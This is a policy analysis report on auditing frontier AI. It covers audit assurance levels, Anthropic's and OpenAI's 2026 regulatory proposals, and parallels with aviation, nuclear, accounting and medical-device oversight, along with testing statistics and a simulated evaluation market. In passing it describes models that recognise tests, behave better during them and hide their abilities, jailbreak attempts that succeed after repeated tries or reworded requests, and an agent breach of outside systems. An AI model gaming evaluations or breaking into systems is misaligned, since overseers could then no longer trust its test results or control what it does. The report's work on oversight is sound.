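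| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, computing records and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks for | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of facilities | Completely new ways of cheating |

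An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it. At AAL-2, the auditor re-runs a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. AISI could not confirm this for GPT-5.5. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable enough to verify compliance with a treaty, for example between the United States and China.

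Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. A leading company might be one that, in the past year, built a system within three months of the best at the time.

In January 2026 they thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought that with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure of both dates. Auditors still lack a dependable way to account for all the computing power a company uses, which they would need to rule out a hidden training run. AAL-4 would also require hardware that can prove what ran on it.

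The levels grade audits, and the paper deliberately leaves open which capabilities call for which level. Its advice for the leading companies relies on AAL-2 audits, which assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Yet a company has most to gain from deception when its model looks dangerous and a competitor is close behind. The advice is reasonable for now because nothing better is available yet. Money is a smaller obstacle than technology, since a leading developer could easily afford an audit at any level. The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

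### Anthropic's move from transparency to binding rules

Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws such as SB 53 that make developers publish information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, where a fixed list of requirements could direct nearly all the compliance work to things that turned out to matter little and omit some of the biggest risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed what a model could do in cyberattacks.

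Amodei would prefer to regulate frontier AI the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit frontier models to testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it delegates most of the testing to manufacturers. The analogy therefore supports a government veto more strongly than it supports independent testing.

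The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The government could eventually do the evaluations itself.

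Anthropic is more tentative about blocking releases in the framework than Amodei is in the essay. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and it offers legislators a set of options. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
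- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the agency to go to court first. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, but then officials could do nothing if they knew that a qualified evaluator with good access had wrongly judged a model safe.

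Two days later, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic that followed no published standard, which shows why officials need some limits. But requiring officials to publish their evidence and defend it quickly before a judge would deal with arbitrary orders and still let a competent agency disagree with an evaluator.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its critics

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would also make testing compulsory. Once the federal testing centre (now CAISSI) had enough skilled staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision and have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

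OpenAI also proposed yearly audits by a firm the developer hires, and periodic technical assessments by organisations that the centre certifies. With all this in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She thinks mandatory evaluation becomes close to advisory if the evaluator can't refuse permission. Publishing the centre's warnings and holding the developer liable afterwards may be enough for most risks, but neither would undo a catastrophe. The deadline makes this worse, because developers would escape evaluation when the centre had too much work to meet it.

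Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it misses a deadline, which seems a good compromise. Given the centre's present budget and trouble keeping a director, a veto with no time limit could delay harmless models for months, as happened with medical devices in Europe.

Her other main objection is that Congress could abolish state laws in a day, but the centre would need years to develop its tests and certify auditors, and in the meantime neither system would work. No agreed measure exists for loss of control, or for progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI wants the centre to develop these measures with developers. Developers have knowledge that the centre needs, but Khan points out that whoever defines the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. Like Stein and colleagues, she thinks that because there are only about five companies to examine,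 the government's own staff could do it without a new private auditing industry.

By September OpenAI was asking for more. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane did not propose giving the government power to veto a release.

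### What the companies stand to gain

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that a complicated certification process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

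Both companies say that their proposed rules should apply only to the largest developers, and Anthropic's thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups. That answers part of the criticism. But a start-up would face the full cost of compliance just as it grew large enough to compete with Anthropic, a problem that Khan compares to a tollbooth.

OpenAI would gain from pre-emption and from keeping the decision on release. Anthropic presumably hopes that strict tests would be harder for its competitors than for itself. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but each proposal is most persuasive where it would hurt the company that wrote it. Anthropic would let a government block its own models and would let injured people sue even a company that had obeyed the federal rules. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability and, in August, surprised observers by asking California to add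 rules to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. By the same reasoning, legislators should look hardest at OpenAI's automatic permission after a missed deadline and Anthropic's option of an agency that can't use its own judgement.

### A working example from defence contracts

The US defence department already runs a scheme in which the examiner changes as the stakes rise. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect the government information they hold. It has three levels:

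- Level 1 covers basic contract information, and the contractor assesses itself.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive but unclassified information. Depending on the contract, either the contractor or an outside assessor does the check.
- Level 3 covers some of that same kind of information where the department wants stronger protection. Government assessors do the check.

According to Covington's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program Final Rule Announced* (2024), every contractor must also formally affirm that it complies. At the two higher levels, a contractor that does not meet certain requirements can get a 180-day conditional certificate while it fixes the shortfalls.

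The Department of Defense is introducing the levels gradually. It began adding them to contracts on 10 November 2025 and said that the first year would consist mainly of self-assessments. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), outside certification follows in the second year and government assessment in the third, and the requirements appear in all contracts after that. The department could ask for government assessments in some programmes from November 2026. This schedule gives private assessors a year to prepare before most contractors need them. It also reserves the government's own assessors for the most sensitive work, which involves fewer companies.

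CMMC is easier to run than AI regulation would be. The government can tell how sensitive its information is before it signs a contract, but a new model has to be tested before anyone knows exactly what it can do. CMMC assessors also work from a list of security measures, and no comparable list exists for making a frontier model safe. A contractor that fails its assessment loses only its defence work. Similarly, OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated models, but developers could still sell them to everyone else.

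### Choosing an acceptable failure rate

Any of these schemes has to settle how safe is safe enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides that question into two steps. First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and under what conditions it has to work. Then a tester measures whether the system meets that limit. The first step is a public judgement, and the second is a technical job that a private firm can do. Regulators now often mix the two by asking for "acceptable" risk without giving a number.

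Levy and Perl take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They note that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. That record depends heavily on how failure is defined, because the 737 MAX's MCAS software worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design was dangerous.

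Their measuring tool makes many small random changes to an input, such as a picture of a road, and records how close each change brings the system to a wrong answer. It uses these measurements to estimate how often the system would make a mistake. On networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 percent of the true probability. Frontier models are vastly larger, and they write text and take actions rather than choosing from a short list of answers. The tool also assumes that its measurements follow a bell curve, which isn't always true. The tool is therefore of limited use for frontier AI at present, but the division of labour doesn't depend on it.

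The simplest test is to run the system many times and count failures. Suppose an authority allows one failure in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough clean trials that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

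0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the tester needs roughly 4,740 trials in all to make the same claim. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the permitted failure rate, so a limit of one in a million requires three million trials.

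Confirming a limit of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead analyse how the parts combine. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion. (Boeing gave up this kind of protection when it let MCAS rely on a single sensor.) Nobody can yet break a frontier model into components with known failure rates and do the same calculation.

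The right limit also depends on how much people use the system. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 tasks, a service that handles a million tasks a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day. If its use grew a hundredfold and the public would not accept more failures in total, the limit would have to fall to one in 100,000, and the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. So a regulator might have to demand more evidence about a popular model even if its capabilities hadn't changed.

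### Attackers and changing models

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble how people will use the system, and both assumptions often fail for frontier models.

Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method, which treats failures as accidents, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If each random attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then by the same formula, someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so they may need far fewer. Once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it, so later safeguard failures are no longer independent of the first.

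Trials can also be too similar to one another. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and runs 100 variations of each, even a slight correlation between results within a scenario greatly reduces the information in the 3,000 trials. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, according to a standard approximation from survey statistics. The tester could then claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 90. Agents that work together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, raise the same problem because one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

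Developers also keep changing their models. A new version may fail in new ways, and so may an old one with a new tool or a weaker filter. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the wording or format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. If a change of format can do that, a tester can't assume that last month's 3,000 trials still apply. Computers can repeat simple tests for every version, but tests that need biologists or professional hackers are too slow and expensive to repeat each time. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which is why AAL-2 auditors look for signs that it is hiding its abilities.

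Failure rates therefore suit ordinary reliability better than misuse. For misuse, a public authority could instead set the minimum effort needed to get past the safeguards, such as a number of weeks of work by a skilled team. The authority would still set the standard, and private testers could check whether a system meets it, though they would have to hire very good attackers.

### What should trigger closer oversight?

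Rules that become stricter with capability need something to set them off. Existing laws and proposals use five main triggers, alone or together.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer can estimate it before training starts | Models that become dangerous through better methods or added tools |
| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger itself | Abilities that nobody tested for, or that the test failed to bring out |
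| Revenue or research spending | It spares small companies and is easy to check | A dangerous model from a small company |
| Number of users | It reflects how far society depends on the model | Models used only inside the company; copies of open models that nobody counts |
| Incidents | They are real events, not predictions | Harm that has not happened yet; incidents that nobody reports |

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which triggers it uses. Anthropic would regulate only companies that have both large training runs and high revenue or research spending. A company with $100 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending would be exempt, however dangerous its model. If meeting either condition were enough, the law would soon cover hundreds of ordinary models. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper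 to train.

A better combination would use computing power or spending to decide who must be tested, and the test results to decide how strict the rules become. The rules could then require more monitoring after release as the number of users grows. An outside examiner should check any result just below a threshold, because the developer has an incentive to stay below it.

Which incidents get reported depends heavily on how the term is defined. In June, OpenAI's blueprint asked for reports only about models already in use, and Anthropic's framework defined loss of control as narrowly as SB 53 does, so neither would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. Lehane now wants developers to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. A regulator should probably receive those notices too, since a series of small break-ins may be the best warning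 of a larger one.

### Capability dates and legal dates

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the more dangerous level. Between those dates, the Illinois legislature passed its bill requiring yearly audits. The audits would start in 2028, at least 16 months after Astra reached the Critical level, which is more than twice as long as OpenAI's models took to get there from High.

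This single comparison relies on one company's own labels. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level, and other abilities may improve more slowly. Legislatures also have good reason to give auditors time to prepare. Still, faster legislation alone would not have helped much. If Congress had enacted Anthropic's framework the day it came out, the duty to engage an evaluator would have begun in December, three months after OpenAI started releasing Astra.

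A law could avoid some of this delay by specifying in advance which stricter duties begin when a model reaches each level of capability. For example, Illinois could have required an outside audit of any Critical model, with state or federal testers filling in until enough auditors were available.

Even then, to finish in time, the auditors would have had to start work inside OpenAI before anyone knew how capable Astra would be. An AAL-2 audit takes months. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

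## What the cases share and where they differ

Examiners have less time with frontier AI than they had in the older industries, but the six tasks are the same. The table shows who held each task in early December 2026 and which way duties last moved. "State" includes bodies under state control, such as the PCAOB.

| Case | Acceptable risk | Standards | Testing | Release | Supervising the checkers | Investigating and enforcing | Latest shift |
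|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | State | State | Mostly the maker | State for designs; Boeing for each new 737 MAX and 787 | State | State | To the maker, July 2026 |
| Nuclear power, US | State | State; INPO sets higher ones | State, INPO and owners | State | State over owners; INPO answers to its members | State, with peer pressure from INPO | To the industry, as the NRC plans fewer inspections |
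| Company accounts, US | State | State | Hired auditor | Hired auditor approves the accounts | State | State | Less public supervision, with a smaller PCAOB budget in 2026 |
| Pollution, Gujarat | State | State | Private auditor, assigned at random | State can close a plant | State | State | To the state, 2015 |
| Medical devices, EU | State | State | Maker and notified body | Notified body, except for most low-risk devices | State | State | To the state, 2021; a pending proposal would partly reverse this |
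| Frontier AI, US federal level | Developer | Developers | Developer and invited outsiders | Developer | Company's board | Developer first, then the states and the FTC | To hired auditors, promised in September 2026 |
| Frontier AI, California | Developer | Developer, under state disclosure rules | Developer; outside audits are voluntary | Developer | State, once it has written its rules | State | To the state, September 2026 |
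| Frontier AI, EU | Developer, but the AI Office can object | Law and a jointly written code | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | Developer; the Commission can withdraw a model | AI Office can question the choice of evaluator | State | To the state, August 2026 |

In all five older fields, the state sets the acceptable risk and enforces the rules, while private parties do at least some of the testing. Private testing of frontier AI is therefore not unusual, but AI developers, even in the EU, also decide how much risk the public should bear.

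The cases differ most in who decides on release, and the number of decisions explains much of the difference. The FAA approves each new aircraft design itself but lets Boeing approve hundreds of finished planes a year. The NRC licenses a small number of reactors, while notified bodies certify thousands of devices. Frontier models are few, like reactors and new aircraft designs, so we would expect a public authority to decide on their release, but none routinely does.

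The table doesn't show how well anyone does a task. For example, the FAA formally supervised Boeing's designees throughout the years when it knew little about MCAS.

### What moved duties in each direction

After disasters and scandals, governments usually supervised private testers more closely but left the testing to them. After the MAX crashes, Congress kept Boeing's designees but gave the FAA more control over them. After Enron, it kept private auditors and created the PCAOB to oversee them, and after PIP, the EU kept notified bodies but made them requalify. Governments presumably had too few examiners to do the testing themselves. Three Mile Island gave the NRC more work but also led the industry to found INPO.

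Loss of trust can shift duties from public to private bodies or the other way. Gujarat's plants had to hire private auditors because a court had lost confidence in the state's inspections. Exposing a conflict of interest sometimes changes little. Borrowers still pay for their own bond ratings years after the 2008 crisis exposed the problem, whereas Gujarat changed how plants get their auditors after researchers measured the false reporting.

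Duties move towards private bodies more quietly, because workload, expertise and cost put pressure on a regulator every year. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the airline blog View from the Wing, compares roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. The comparison exaggerates the FAA's difficulty, since checking a design takes fewer people than creating one, but no plausible budget would close the gap.

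The same article reports that FAA officials tried in August 2023 to give Boeing back the final check on new planes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria. Inspectors were finding more problems on the 737, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. The door-plug accident in January 2024 ended the attempt. The FAA had much better evidence by July 2026, but some of its officials had wanted to return the work without it.

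### Has growing capability ever been enough?

The older fields contain no clear example of the state taking over a task solely because a product became more powerful. More complicated aircraft instead made the FAA depend more on manufacturers' engineers. The EU moved breast implants into its strictest class years before the PIP fraud was discovered, but the implants had not become more powerful. Regulators had presumably changed their minds about the risk.

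AI provides better examples of how capability, or the expectation of it, can lead governments to act. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk became law before any frontier model had caused a known disaster. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview helped bring about the White House's order of June 2026. But of these three measures, only the EU's rules gave a regulator the power to test a model and withdraw it.

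We should be careful about drawing general lessons from these cases because famous failures are overrepresented among them. If 80 of 100 industries relied on private checking and 20 on state checking, and a tenth of each group had a scandal, eight of the ten scandals would involve private checking even though neither method was safer. Scandals also prompt reforms, so a collection of scandals makes shifts towards the state look more common than they are. Few people have heard of the private laboratories that test radio equipment in the United States, perhaps because they have had no memorable failures.

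### The three-step logic

Stein and colleagues included radio equipment among their nine auditing regimes. They chose regimes in critical industries with a high rate of innovation, which reduces the bias towards famous failures. Eight are American, and the ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms. The paper separates developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, since different bodies can do each. It then proposes three steps for choosing an auditor:

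1. Assess how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. A public body, or an auditor that it appoints, should do the most critical work.
2. Consider efficiency. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. Private auditors have an advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
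3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

The researchers rated each industry as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on seven factors and averaged the ratings. The factors were the four aspects of criticality, market concentration, the rarity of the necessary skills and public attention. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored 2.66, aviation 2.43 and medical software 2.29, and public bodies were heavily involved in all three. Accounting and radio equipment each scored 1.43, and private parties did most of the auditing in both.

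Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that runs from below cybersecurity for power grids to above cybersecurity for nuclear plants. People who expect catastrophes will put AI at the top of the range and others will put it near the bottom, so the score can't determine who should audit AI.

Some of the ratings are also crude. To rate the harm medical software could do to outsiders, the researchers used the British government's estimate for accidents involving dangerous goods, which has little to do with medicine. They rated this harm high, although the likelihood and impact they list count as low on their own scale. Rating it low would give medical software a score of 2.0, the same as online platforms.

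### What the state would do, and with how many people

Applying these steps to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors could examine how a company is run, most of its security, and how its models perform on standard tests that need only ordinary access. The state would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

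Their estimate that a public body might need hundreds of people is based mainly on staffing at other regulators. They counted the staff each American regulator uses for audits and scaled the number to the American generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. The aviation ratio gives 600 to 900 people, medical devices 100 to 200, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The researchers call this a rough first attempt. If the industry's revenue doubled, the estimate would double, even if developers released no more models.

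The figure of fewer than 30 people for accounting makes supervising private auditors look cheaper than it is, because the researchers counted only two officials at the SEC and left out the PCAOB, which has a budget of $362 million. A government that expects to save most of the money by licensing private AI auditors will probably be disappointed.

The paper also reports a survey of 11 specialists on the work needed to audit one model. If the risks prove serious, their estimates range from 10 to 100 people for a month for each of four demanding kinds of test: expert attempts to misuse the model, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use it, and studies of its effects on society. Together the four would take 40 to 400 person-months, or about 3 to 33 person-years, so testing ten major models a year would occupy 33 to 333 people. The EU's AI Office has about 125 employees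 for all its duties, so it could manage the low estimate but not the high one.

### Testing the logic on three cases

The aircraft case fits fairly well. By this logic, the FAA should judge an unfamiliar flight-control system itself and can leave routine checks of finished planes to the manufacturer, because those checks are numerous and follow a settled procedure. The FAA reached a similar division of work in July 2026. But it could not apply the first step properly to MCAS, because it didn't know how critical the software was.

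Medical devices are a harder test. A new heart valve is equally dangerous on both sides of the Atlantic, yet a federal agency reviews it in the United States and a private notified body reviews it in Europe, so criticality can't explain the difference. Stein and colleagues briefly compared the American regimes with European and British ones and found no major deviations, which is hard to accept for devices. If their logic is treated as advice, it favours the American arrangement for the riskiest products. The higher recall rate among devices that Europe approved first weakly supports this advice, but the American arrangement also makes patients wait longer for new devices.

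The Hugging Face investigation had nearly every feature that should warrant a public examiner. Outsiders had suffered the harm, the records were confidential, and verifying OpenAI's account required substantial resources. OpenAI invited METR, and Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient in the hope of further work. METR's investigators admitted feeling similar pressure. However, no American public body had both the power to demand the records and enough people able to interpret them. With a suitable law, a public authority could have appointed METR and compelled OpenAI to give it access, combining METR's skills with a prosecutor's powers.

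The logic describes how industries divide their audits and assumes that a good match between auditor and risk produces good auditing. The MAX and PIP cases give reason to doubt that existing arrangements always match auditors to risks well. According to the paper, public bodies in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, learned from continued access to companies' information and wrote more standardised guidance, which allowed private auditors to do more of the work. Duties in AI could change over time in the same way, with private auditors taking over a test once it becomes routine while the state's own examiners move on to newer risks.

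### A simulated market for AI evaluation

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulates an AI industry, since nobody can rerun a real one under different rules. The simulation contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The companies divide their money between research, safety and product development. The evaluator scores them on a set of benchmarks (standard tests) that grows to 13, and the other participants react to the results. Language models made the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determined them in others.

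The main experiment varied how much of each benchmark the evaluator kept secret, which should make it harder for companies to train for the test. It measured the gap between a company's score and the satisfaction of customers who needed the skills tested. In the runs with language models, moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten language-model runs.

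This happened because the secret version of a test may reward a slightly different mix of abilities. A score in the simulation is a weighted sum of six abilities. If **c** is the list of a company's ability levels and **w** the list of weights, then for the same company the change in the score, and so in the gap, is

Δ*g* = **c** · (**w**<sub>private</sub> − **w**<sub>public</sub>)

Suppose the private version of a medical test moves 0.1 of its weight from knowledge to reasoning. A company at 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning gains 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.02 points without becoming more useful to doctors. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only how the evaluator reported scores, the consistent pattern disappeared.

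The result depends on many assumptions. The researchers set the benchmark weights by hand and calculated customer satisfaction with a formula. When they measured the gap only for customers who cared most about safety, it switched between narrowing and widening on four of the 13 benchmarks. No company enters or leaves the market, and the simulation omits regulators who must approve a product before sale and developers' internal tests for dangerous abilities. The regulator reacts to incidents and market concentration, so the simulation can't show whether greater capability alone would lead to public control. The researchers offer it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. It does suggest that someone other than the evaluator should check that a secret test measures what it is meant to measure. A public supervisor could do this without revealing the questions.

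In a smaller comparison, closer to the auditee-pays problem, the evaluator sold companies early access to new benchmarks and extra attempts at the tests, and published the best result. This inflates scores even if the evaluator never lies. If a company makes ten equally good attempts and the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. In the two runs with language models, the average gap widened by about 0.01. Market concentration fell in those runs but tended to rise in the 30 runs with fixed rules, so we can conclude little about the wider market from this comparison.

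Companies do choose among results, however. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models. A rule against false reports would not prevent this, so auditors would also have to disclose how many attempts the developer made.

### How AI differs from the older fields

The small number of frontier developers is a reason for the state to do the testing, but that number may grow. Hatz describes Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which suggests that key ideas about AI would leak even under wartime secrecy and that rival teams would stay close behind. If many more companies could build dangerous models, the state would need private auditors to do some of the testing.

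Developers also have more control over access than companies in the older fields. NRC inspectors don't need a company's permission to inspect its reactor, but in most countries a developer can decide who examines its models and for how long. It is up to the state to change this, though the examiners can still be private, as in Gujarat.

Dave and colleagues point out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical trial outcomes or airworthiness standards. This disagreement favours private and academic work on developing tests, since several groups with different ideas are more likely than one agency to find a good method. It also favours having a public body judge the results, because without an agreed pass mark the judge is also deciding how much risk is acceptable. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks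 are well understood and the procedure is standard.

Because models change rapidly, there is a case for having the developer do routine testing, since its staff know about each new version first and can test it overnight. A public body could repeat a sample of those tests, much as the FAA compared its own findings with Boeing's. But Boeing was building the same types of aircraft throughout that eight-month comparison, and a frontier developer might replace its model before the comparison ended. The public body would have to compare results much faster and judge the developer's testing methods as well as each model.

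General-purpose models also have uses that their developers can't foresee. A heart valve has one use, but a single model may draft contracts for a law firm and operate software for a bank. The organisations that use the model are usually best placed to test it on their own work, with help from their industries' regulators. A public body is better suited to collecting reports of failures, because a hospital has no easy way to learn that a bank has found the same flaw.

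A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in normal use. PIP's staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived, but an AI model's test results could mislead examiners without anyone at the company intending it. To detect this, examiners need to compare test results with records of real use and study the model's inner workings. This work requires deep access to sensitive information, which favours public examiners or private ones the state appoints. Developers should still do the daily monitoring, since outsiders can't watch everything a model does.

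Finally, an AI accident could be too large to learn from. Aviation regulators investigate a crash and change the rules before the next one. Disasters have also been a main reason for giving the state more control. Neither response helps if society can't recover from the first catastrophe. This possibility favours a public decision on acceptable risk before release, and public investigation of small incidents.

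Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A favourable audit might have the same effect on a developer racing a close competitor. A government that requires audits but can't stop a release will have little protection against this.
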